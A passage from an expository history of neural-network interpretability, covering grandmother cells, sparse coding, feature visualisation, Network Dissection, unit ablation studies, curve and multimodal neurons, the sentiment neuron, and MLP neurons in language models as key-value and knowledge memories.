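More than half of the units that respond would look like grandmother cells, even though each also helps to encode about 199 other things. This objection is hard to answer with more recordings of the same kind, because recording sessions with patients are short. Quian Quiroga himself favoured a sparse distributed code as the explanation for his results.

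Plaut and McClelland also thought that the localist account, as far as anyone had spelled it out, faced more fundamental difficulties. An obvious one is deciding what counts as a single thing. But their reply also made their own account harder to test, because if a distributed code can be as sparse as one likes, it is hard to say which recording would count against it. Page later argued in *Localist models are compatible with information measures* that measurements of sparseness do not rule out localist models either. Researchers would need evidence about whether a cell contributes to representing more than one thing to distinguish the two accounts, and a recording shows only when the cell fires.

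### Networks that hold several words at once

In its account of the dispute, *Discover* magazine (2009) compared a face-recognition network to a football crowd that makes huge pictures by holding up coloured squares. One person may hold up the same colour for several pictures, and no processor in the network behaves like a grandmother cell. Researchers can check this in an artificial network by examining each unit. Bowers and his colleagues Ivan Vankov, Markus Damian and Colin Davis looked for conditions under which training would produce units that behave like grandmother cells.

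They started from the problem that Feldman had illustrated with grandmother at the White House, the blending of patterns that are active together. Psychologists call it the superposition catastrophe. The three-unit codes for a cat (1, 1, 0), a dog (1, 0, 1) and a bus (0, 1, 1) show how it happens:

| Active together | Local code | Distributed code, units on or off | Distributed code, activations added |
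|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
| cat and bus | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |
| dog and bus | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 2) |

With units that are simply on or off, all three pairs look the same in the distributed code. The local code keeps them apart.

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues trained a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into the network, to hold several words at once over the same set of units. It learned units selective for single letters or words, and it learned more of them when it had to hold more words at once. These units came from training, whereas the standing complaint about localist models had been that researchers put such units in by hand. Bowers and colleagues suggested that the cortex may have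 selective neurons for the same reason, since short-term memory also has to keep several things active together.

The simulations show that a network's task can make its units selective, but not that local codes are the only way to avoid ambiguity. The last column of the table has no ambiguity because the activations there add up instead of stopping at 1. Willshaw's calculation had already suggested that patterns of about 20 units in a million would rarely be confused. Whether the simulations apply to the brain is a separate question, as it was for Zipser and Andersen's model of area 7a.

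### Sparse coding

A more direct way to get selective units is to penalise activity. Bruno Olshausen and David Field did this in 1996 to explain neurons in the primary visual cortex whose receptive fields are small, oriented and tuned to detail of a certain size. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, gave their network no labels and no task except to describe small patches of natural photographs. Each unit $i$ has a pattern $\phi_i$, and the network rebuilds a patch $I$ by adding up the patterns in proportion to the units' activations $a_i$. Training minimises the error of the copy plus a charge for activity:

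$$E = \sum_{\text{pixels}}\left(I - \sum_i a_i\phi_i\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily activity counts. The absolute value is one of several penalties that have much the same effect.

The patterns that emerged were short edges and bars at various positions, angles and sizes, much like the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. Principal component analysis had failed to produce them, and in a companion paper Olshausen and Field (1996) show that the principal components of such patches are not localised.

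The penalty on activity gives the individual units their meaning. The model rebuilds each patch as a plain weighted sum, so without the penalty, Smolensky's rotation argument would apply in full. Suppose a patch matches one unit's pattern exactly, so that two units have activations of (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees describes the same patch with activations of about (0.71, 0.71). The sum of the squares is 1 in both cases, so a penalty on squares would not change. But the sum of the absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41, so a penalty on absolute values is lower for the original axes.

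Lehky and Sejnowski had obtained similar receptive fields by training a network to judge curvature, so the match with the visual cortex does not show that cortical cells serve a sparse code.

Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, went on to use more units than the patches have dimensions. Many combinations of activations then reproduce the same patch, and the penalty selects one with little activity. Sparse autoencoders later applied the same idea to the activations of language models. Because the units' patterns overlap, a unit may stay inactive on an edge that it partly matches if another unit matches the edge better. Its responses are therefore more selective than its own pattern would suggest.

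## Object detectors in image networks and whether they matter, 2009–2021

Each unit in Olshausen and Field's network had a small picture that clearly showed an edge. The first hidden layer of most image networks is just as easy to inspect, because one can display a unit's incoming weights as an image. Deeper units take their input from other hidden units, so their weights don't form a picture. In 2006, researchers found a practical way to train networks with many layers, and most of the units they wanted to understand after that were deeper ones.

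### Building an image for a unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed a method that they called activation maximisation. Training adjusts the weights to suit the images. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image to suit one unit:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho}\; h(x)$$

$h(x)$ is the unit's summed input for the image $x$, and $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$ as a vector of pixel values. If the length were not fixed at $\rho$, the search could raise the sum indefinitely by increasing the contrast.

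The search starts from random pixels. For each pixel, backpropagation calculates how much the sum would change if that pixel changed slightly, and the list of these numbers is the gradient. The program moves the image a step in the direction of the gradient, rescales it to the fixed length, and repeats these steps until the sum hardly rises.

In a two-pixel example, images are kept at length 1 and a first-layer unit has weights 3 and 4. The image (1, 0) gives a sum of 3. The gradient is (3, 4), and adding half of it to the image gives (2.5, 2), which rescales to (0.78, 0.62) and gives a sum of 4.84. A second step gives (0.66, 0.75) and a sum of 4.99. The search is approaching (0.6, 0.8), which is the weights scaled to length 1 and gives a sum of 5. So for a first-layer unit, the method only recovers the weights, which were already visible. For a deeper unit, the gradient changes with the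 image, and searches from different starting points may end at different images.

Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit, on networks trained on handwritten digits or on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same picture. Units in the third layer of the digit networks produced shapes like fragments of digits, and some units in the photograph networks produced corners. Each picture mainly activated the unit it was made for. But with patches 20 pixels wide, different starts no longer led to the same picture. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the earlier images were simple.

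For full-sized photographs, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several forms of regularisation, rules that steer the search towards natural-looking images, because earlier versions had produced less recognisable ones. The resulting pictures are clearer, but they depend on the rules as well as on the unit. Getting the same picture from different starting points also doesn't show that a unit stands for one thing. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), the search for one unit in a late layer kept producing the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

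### The face neuron and the cat neuron

A result from a network trained without labels made single neurons famous again. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether something like a grandmother cell could arise from unlabelled images alone. They built a descendant of Olshausen and Field's model, a nine-layer autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) with a billion connections and a penalty on activity. They trained it for three days on 1,000 machines, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos.

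They then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, 13,026 of which showed faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds, counted an image as a face if the neuron's activation exceeded the threshold, and kept the best result.

| Method | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0% |
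| Best neuron after training | 81.7% |

Picking the best of many neurons would produce some success by luck, but the untrained network's results show that this effect was small. When Le and colleagues removed the images with detectable faces from the training set, the best neuron reached only 72.5 per cent accuracy, so the original network had learned its face neuron from faces. That face neuron also kept responding when a face was larger, smaller or turned to the side.

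The cat neuron received much of the publicity, but it was a weaker detector, classifying 74.8 per cent of images correctly on a test with the same share of positive images. Le and colleagues had also started from three concepts (faces, cats and human bodies) and looked for the best neuron for each. That procedure can show that a few selective neurons exist, but not what a typical neuron in the network does.

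### Random directions look meaningful too

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) challenged the assumption that individual neurons are a special place to look when trying to understand a network. The paper is best known for its other finding, that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it.

If $\phi(x)$ is a layer's list of activations for an image $x$, the usual method finds the images with the highest value at one position in the list. Szegedy and colleagues also drew a random direction $v$ and found the images with the highest value of

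$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle = v_1\phi_1(x) + v_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + v_n\phi_n(x)$$

The handwritten digits that most activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those with the highest activation along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, the images picked out by random directions also looked as meaningful as those picked out by single units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the whole space of activations and that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

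Szegedy and colleagues judged this by eye, from a handful of top images per direction, and that test is too easy to pass. Suppose that unit 1 responds only to zebras and unit 2 only to buses, each with a strength of 1, and that a random direction gives the two units weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Zebras then score 0.8 and buses score 0.6. The ten highest-scoring images are all zebras, as they are for unit 1, even though the direction responds to buses three-quarters as strongly. The researchers acknowledged that top images do not explain how a direction behaves on other inputs.

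### Network Dissection

Settling the question required scoring neurons and random directions on more than their top few images. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this using images labelled with the location of each object, part, material or colour, covering about 1,200 concepts in all.

A unit in these networks produces a map of activations for each image. Bau and colleagues set a threshold for each unit that only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all maps exceed. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and compared the region above the threshold with the region that each label covers:

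$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in at least one of them}}$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both, the score is 500/2,000 = 0.25. A unit whose best score was above 0.04 counted as a detector for the concept that gave that score.

That is a low bar, since two regions of equal size reach it with an overlap of just under 8 per cent. On the other hand, a unit's region is so small that the unit can hardly score well on a common concept. If grass covers 5 per cent of the area, a unit whose region covers 0.5 per cent scores at most 0.5/5 = 0.1, even if that region lies entirely on grass. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

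Raters also judged whether the labels fitted. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, they had found 194 of 256 units interpretable. For these units, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, partly because the collection had too few labels for simple textures.

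Bau and colleagues used the old argument about rotating the axes to test Szegedy's claim that most directions are meaningful. They multiplied a layer's 256 activations by a random rotation $Q$, which replaced each unit with a random mixture of all 256. If the claim were true, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the units did, but they matched 80 per cent fewer. With partial rotations, the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation grew.

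The original axes were far easier to label than the rotated ones. The network's accuracy cannot explain this difference because, as in Smolensky's argument, reversing the rotation before the next layer gives exactly the same answers. The difference is good evidence that training had aligned many features with neurons, as one would expect of a privileged basis.

How well single units match concepts varies with the training method. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread during training, raised accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but considerably reduced the number of concepts with a matching unit. Bau and colleagues suggested that the rescaling makes it easy for training to rotate the axes of the representation, so that concepts may no longer line up with single units. They concluded that interpretability is distinct from accuracy and has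 to be measured separately.

Their test compared neurons only with random directions, and a chosen direction might do better than either. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi explored this possibility in 2018. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) presents the rotation result alongside the finding that a concept usually involves several neurons and a neuron takes part in several concepts. Both can be true because a neuron may detect lamps better than a random mixture of neurons does and still be only one of five neurons that respond to them.

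### Selective units and important units

A label describes what activates a unit, and the network may make little use of that unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, checked whether selective units matter more than others. They measured selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

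The first term is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and the second is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on the other classes scores 0.8.

They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error grew. In a network that classifies digits, selectivity and the increase in error had a rank correlation of 0.095, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to increase the error less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

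Morcos and colleagues had other reasons to doubt that good networks depend on selective units. When the researchers removed units, networks trained to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and data, the five that did best on new images withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units, including activation maximisation, "may be misleading".

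In these networks, setting a unit to its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero, although it should be the gentler form of ablation. Morcos and colleagues therefore used zeros throughout.

Their index also measures only how strongly a neuron prefers a single class over the average of the others, so it can give a low score to a neuron that detects a broader category. Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals. A perfect animal detector, which activates at 1 on every animal and 0 on every vehicle, has $\mu_{\max} = 1$ and $\mu_{\text{rest}} = 5/9$, so its selectivity is only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues warned that they had measured only selectivity for classes and that their result might not extend to other features.

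### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and agreed that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy. They then measured accuracy on each class separately. Their AlexNet sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on that class by 50 points.

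Losses like these barely change overall accuracy because it averages over 365 classes. A 50-point drop in one class lowers it by 50/365, or about 0.14 points, and small gains in other classes can offset that. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes is bound to turn up some large drops in accuracy by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer, using a rotation like the one in *Network Dissection*. Accuracy on the worst-hit classes fell less than when they removed units, so the specialisation was specific to the neuron axes.

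The more selective a unit was, the more its removal hurt the network's performance on the worst-affected class, though removing more selective units did no more damage overall. Given a unit's selectivity for each class, a simple program correctly predicted the worst-affected class in 38 per cent of cases in networks that were new to it, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing among 365 classes.

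Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues disagreed mostly about how to measure the damage from removing a unit. Morcos and colleagues were right that a selective unit is not especially important to the network as a whole, but Zhou and colleagues showed that many such units are important for particular classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture: some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

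### Training a network to be less selective

All these experiments removed units from networks that had already learned to rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that removing units this way cannot show whether a network could have learned without selective units. Ablation may also miss a property that several units share.

They instead put the selectivity index into the quantity that training minimises:

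$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

With a negative $\alpha$, selectivity raises the loss, so training pushes it down. With a positive $\alpha$, training pushes it up. Leavitt and Morcos used this on several networks. One of them, which classified small photographs from a set called Tiny ImageNet, gave these results:

| Setting | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
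|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| $\alpha = -1$ | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| $\alpha = -3$ | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary training |

Reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 in a network trained on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at the highest setting the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

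A network could score low on the index and still be selective if it encoded class information in combinations of units instead of single neurons. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, that maximum fell too, so the information had not simply moved to other directions. It stayed about the same in those last two layers, where the clearest object detectors usually appear, so some of the selectivity there may well have moved into combinations of units instead of disappearing.

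The experiment makes it hard to argue that image networks need units devoted to single classes. It is weaker evidence about units that detect parts or materials. A wheel detector responds to cars, trucks and buses, so a penalty on class selectivity does little to suppress it. A network full of such detectors would score low on the class selectivity index but still be quite easy to interpret.

### Taking out the snow and the trees

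In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a larger network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to aeroplanes, though the training set had no "aeroplane" label. This unit showed that a detector with a low overlap score can still be a good one. Its score was only 0.09, but a simple threshold on its activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects in a separate collection with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent.

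They next ranked the units by how much the removal of each one hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four together lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. They also removed larger groups:

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | Choosing among 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
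|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same pattern held on average across all 365 classes. Twenty units per class is in line with Feldman's estimate of about 20 units per concept, although Bau and colleagues chose the number themselves. The result also shows how far these networks are from a local code, since the network recognises a ski resort by a group of units, most of which help with other scenes too. The units that mattered to the most classes were also the ones that best matched a concept. A snow unit, for example, would also be useful for glaciers and igloos, so it would have low class selectivity even though its label was good.

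They then turned to a generator, a network that produces pictures from random numbers. A generator's units activate before there is any picture, so they can help draw a tree but cannot detect one. In a generator trained on pictures of churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled the gaps with the parts of the buildings that the trees had covered. The same study found the door units that drew doors in walls but not in the sky.

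This is more convincing than an ablation that only lowers a score, because anyone can see which object disappeared and that the rest of the scene stayed. But the labels do not capture everything these generators do. In a generator trained on kitchens, a window unit stayed off for some pictures that contained windows, so other units must also be able to produce windows.

### Seven lines of evidence for a curve detector

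All these studies covered hundreds of units with one or two measurements each. In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI argued in an essay called *Zoom In* for studying fewer units in much more detail. They compared this to early microscopy, when biologists learned a great deal by looking closely at individual cells. They claimed that networks consist of features that people can understand, that the weights between features form circuits that people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They defined a feature as a direction in the space of neuron activations, which was often a single neuron in the network they studied. Their approach could therefore still apply after researchers discovered that some features do not align with single neurons.

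Their best case was a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. They claimed that each neuron detects curves at a particular angle, and they offered seven kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | The search produces images full of curves |
| Photographs | Those that activate the neuron strongly contain curves at the expected angle |
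| Drawn curves | The neuron responds to artificial curves near its preferred angle |
| Rotation | As a curve turns, one neuron falls silent and the next in the family takes over |
| Incoming weights | The neuron combines earlier line detectors so that their lines form a curve |
| Outgoing weights | Later neurons use it to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes |
| A hand-made copy | Weights that a person sets from this account give similar behaviour |

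The first four pieces of evidence concern what activates the neuron. Such evidence is not enough, because the units in Lehky and Sejnowski's network looked like edge detectors but served to judge curvature. The incoming and outgoing weights address that problem. The hand-made copy is the most demanding test, since a person who has misunderstood the mechanism is unlikely to succeed in rebuilding it.

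Olah and colleagues conceded that the evidence did not rule out some rare, quite different stimulus that also activates a curve detector. They had also chosen a favourable example. A curve detector is only a few layers from the pixels, and researchers can draw every variant of a curve by changing its angle and radius, then predict the neuron's response, but they cannot draw every variant of a dog's head. The essay also described neurons in the same network that no single label fit, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

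### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

In March 2021 Gabriel Goh, Olah and colleagues described neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with their captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider", and to Spider-Man, in costume and in drawings. Goh and his colleagues compared these neurons with the human cell that responded to Halle Berry's face and to her name.

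The comparison is apt, and the old difficulty of deciding what counts as one thing applies here too. Spiders and Spider-Man look nothing alike. A person who knows the comics will see a single theme in a neuron that responds to both, but someone who has never heard of them would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This mistake was also evidence that a written word activates the same neurons in CLIP as the object it names, though it doesn't by itself show which neurons are responsible. A related test came closer to identifying them. The researchers found a neuron that responded to money and to piggy banks, and showed that putting dollar signs over a photograph of a dog could make the network classify it as a piggy bank.

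### Asking people to predict a neuron

In 2021 Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people could predict what activates a unit. They showed people images that activated the unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. People who saw synthetic images made by activation maximisation were right 82 per cent of the time, and those who saw ordinary photographs from the data set were right 92 per cent of the time. The units were therefore fairly predictable, but after twelve years of work, synthetic images were still no more informative than data set photographs, the simple method that Erhan and colleagues had set out to improve on.

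Networks had meanwhile grown much larger. Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) and found that neither larger models nor larger training sets made units more readable. The newest models appeared even less readable than older ones. The models differed in design as well as size, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause, but it counts against the hope that larger networks, with more units to spare, would mix concepts less.

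These tests are limited because the two new photographs usually come from opposite extremes of a unit's activation, and a person can tell these apart without knowing what activates the unit moderately.

In a study from November 2024, revised in March 2026, Julien Colin and colleagues ran experiments to compare how easily people could interpret single neurons and learned directions, each of which combines many neurons. An algorithm had chosen the directions so that a few at a time could account for a layer's activations. People found the directions easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers, and the directions also contributed more to the networks' decisions. This is compatible with the rotation test of 2017, because a random rotation mixes features that training had kept apart, while an algorithm that looks for sparse directions can separate features that a neuron had mixed.

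## Neurons in language models, 2015–2024

While some researchers labelled neurons in image networks, others did the same for networks that process and generate text. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues examined LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward, as Elman's networks did. They found units that tracked the position in a line or were active inside quotation marks. The 2021 survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* describes position units that were positive at the start of a sentence, neutral in the middle and negative towards the end. Such units can help a network predict the next character, for example by indicating that a quotation still needs closing.

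### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a larger LSTM, with one layer of 4,096 units, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character, and gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

To find out what the network had learned, they ran labelled reviews through it and recorded the values of its 4,096 units at the end of each one. They then trained a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews using a weighted sum of these values. The training penalised the absolute sizes of the weights, much as Olshausen and Field had penalised activity, so weights that didn't help shrank to zero. Surprisingly few units kept a nonzero weight, according to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), and one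 of them was almost sufficient by itself. On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on that unit gave 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096.

The unit's value changed as the network read, and it responded to more than good and bad words. On the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it dropped after "lost" and dropped further at the end, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

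The unit also affected what the network wrote. Radford and colleagues held it at 1 or −1 while the network generated text, and one setting produced favourable reviews while the other produced complaints. The complaints sometimes included positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. The study therefore showed both what the unit responded to and what it did, which most studies of image networks had not done for a single unit.

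They were not certain why sentiment had ended up in one unit. They suggested that knowing the sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review, and that the LSTM's design might play a part. An LSTM's gates multiply each unit's value separately, which could encourage features to line up with units. This is the usual argument for a privileged basis, applied to multiplication instead of ReLU.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the further claim that this unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Using the published network, they trained new classifiers with and without the unit and tested them on four sets of reviews:

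| Units the classifier could use | SST (film) | MR (film) | CR (products) | IMDB (film) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset but one, where accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 units at random, 1,000 times, and most draws made a better classifier than the sentiment unit alone.

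This refutes the claim that sentiment was confined to one unit. But the classifier was retrained after each deletion, so it could learn to use information that remained in other units. The experiment doesn't show how removing the unit would have affected the text the network generated, and it doesn't contradict the steering results. A group of 100 units is also much larger than a single unit. The network seems to have represented sentiment both in a single unit and in a distributed code.

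They also found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review in the first set reduced accuracy with all units from 91.8 to 52.2 per cent, because the final state depends heavily on the last text the network processed. Averaging the units' values over the whole review largely removed the problem but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found a direction for sentiment in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI transformer. Some MLP neurons added to the stream along this direction, each contributing part of the sentiment signal, but no single neuron carried all of it. Several of these neurons had narrow roles. One responded to phrases like "not hesitate", and another to words like "however" after something negative.

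### MLP layers as memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, but early studies of transformers focused mostly on attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each MLP neuron works like an entry in a memory. Its incoming weights are a key $k_i$, which matches some pattern in the text so far, and its outgoing weights are a value $v_i$, which makes certain next words more likely. Keys and values are new names for parts of the ordinary MLP formula, and renaming them doesn't show that the patterns or the words will make sense. Geva and colleagues tested whether they do in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer.

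Geva et al. (2021) sampled ten neurons from each layer of a language model, 160 in all, and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern.

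In the lower layers, the patterns mostly concerned surface features of the text. One neuron in the first layer, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". From the tenth layer up, the patterns more often concerned meaning. A neuron in layer 13 responded when a sentence broke off partway through a range of times, as in "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

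The students counted patterns without judging whether they were unrelated, so an average of 3.6 patterns is weaker evidence that these neurons are polysemantic than it sounds. In the one fully published example, the two patterns are "ends with the word 'press'" and "press/news related". Some excerpts fit both, while others are about pressing a button. Someone could describe this neuron as having one pattern with a few exceptions, or as mixing two meanings of a word.

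To read the outgoing weights, Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the matrix $E$ that the model uses at the very end to turn its internal vector into a score for every word:

$$p_i = \text{softmax}(v_i \cdot E)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the first ten layers, the most probable word almost never matched the next word in the excerpt that activated the neuron most. Matches became more common from layer 11, reaching 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess from a vocabulary of about 270,000 words. One neuron in layer 15 promoted "part", which was the next word in 92 per cent of its top 50 excerpts, such as one ending "owing in large".

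An agreement of 3.5 per cent is far above chance, but it gives no simple rule connecting most neurons' patterns to one next word. The test is strict, because a neuron may promote a group of suitable words without ranking the right one first. The calculation also assumes that every layer uses the same coding as the final layer, which Geva and colleagues called naive, so the outgoing weights in lower layers may have clear effects that this method cannot show.

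Even perfect descriptions of single memories would not give the layer's answer directly. For a typical input, between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's favourite word was not the favourite of any of its neurons. An invented pair of neurons shows how this can happen:

| | cat | dog | horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 adds | 3 | 2 | 0 |
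| Neuron 2 adds | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 |

"Dog" ranks first when the two neurons' effects are combined, although it ranks first for neither neuron alone. This result depends on each neuron's second-ranked word, which a short label for the neuron would probably leave out.

### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's top excerpts can suggest a clear meaning in one dataset and an equally clear but unrelated meaning in another. They studied BERT, a transformer from Google that learned to fill in missing words. The questions from the website Quora with the highest values on neuron 221 of the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. The top sentences from novels were about characters handling objects, such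 as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

The researchers then labelled the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions, along with random groups of sentences for comparison. Two people looked at each group without knowing whether its sentences had been chosen at random. Both found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons, 82 per cent of the random directions and 14 per cent of the random groups. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

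Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The questions in a collection may form separate clusters, one about songs, one about cooking and so on. Some cluster will lie furthest along any direction we choose, and the top ten sentences may all come from it. They will then have an obvious theme even if the direction has nothing to do with it. A different collection has different clusters, so the same direction will appear to have a different theme.

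Bolukbasi and colleagues found directions with some consistent content. They divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Depending on the collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. But only 1.9 per cent of the pairs showed it in all four collections.

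Their "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final output for each sentence, not hidden activations inside an MLP. These coordinates did not form a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to be clearer than random directions. The study is therefore weak evidence that MLP neurons cannot be interpreted. Its concern about data still applies to MLP neurons, because a reader who sees only one kind of text may miss most of what activates a neuron. Geva and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they searched their model's training text.

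The 2021 survey mentions a less dramatic case, a neuron that seemed to detect horse racing. When researchers wrote new sentences to test it, they found that it responded to racing in general.

### Knowledge neurons

A language model can usually complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin". Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the MLP neurons responsible for such facts in a version of BERT with 36,864 of them. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the probability $P$ of the right answer:

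$$\text{attribution} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $w$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar{w}$ is its normal value on this prompt. The formula adds up the slopes as the activation rises from zero to normal, in practice over 20 steps. This avoids the underestimates that can result from using only the slope at the normal value, as Mozer and Smolensky did. For a single neuron, the exact result is $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability lost by setting that neuron to zero.

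A neuron might score highly because it helps with the grammar of one prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore used several wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but that number is partly a product of the method, because they adjusted the cut-off until the average for each type of fact was between two and five.

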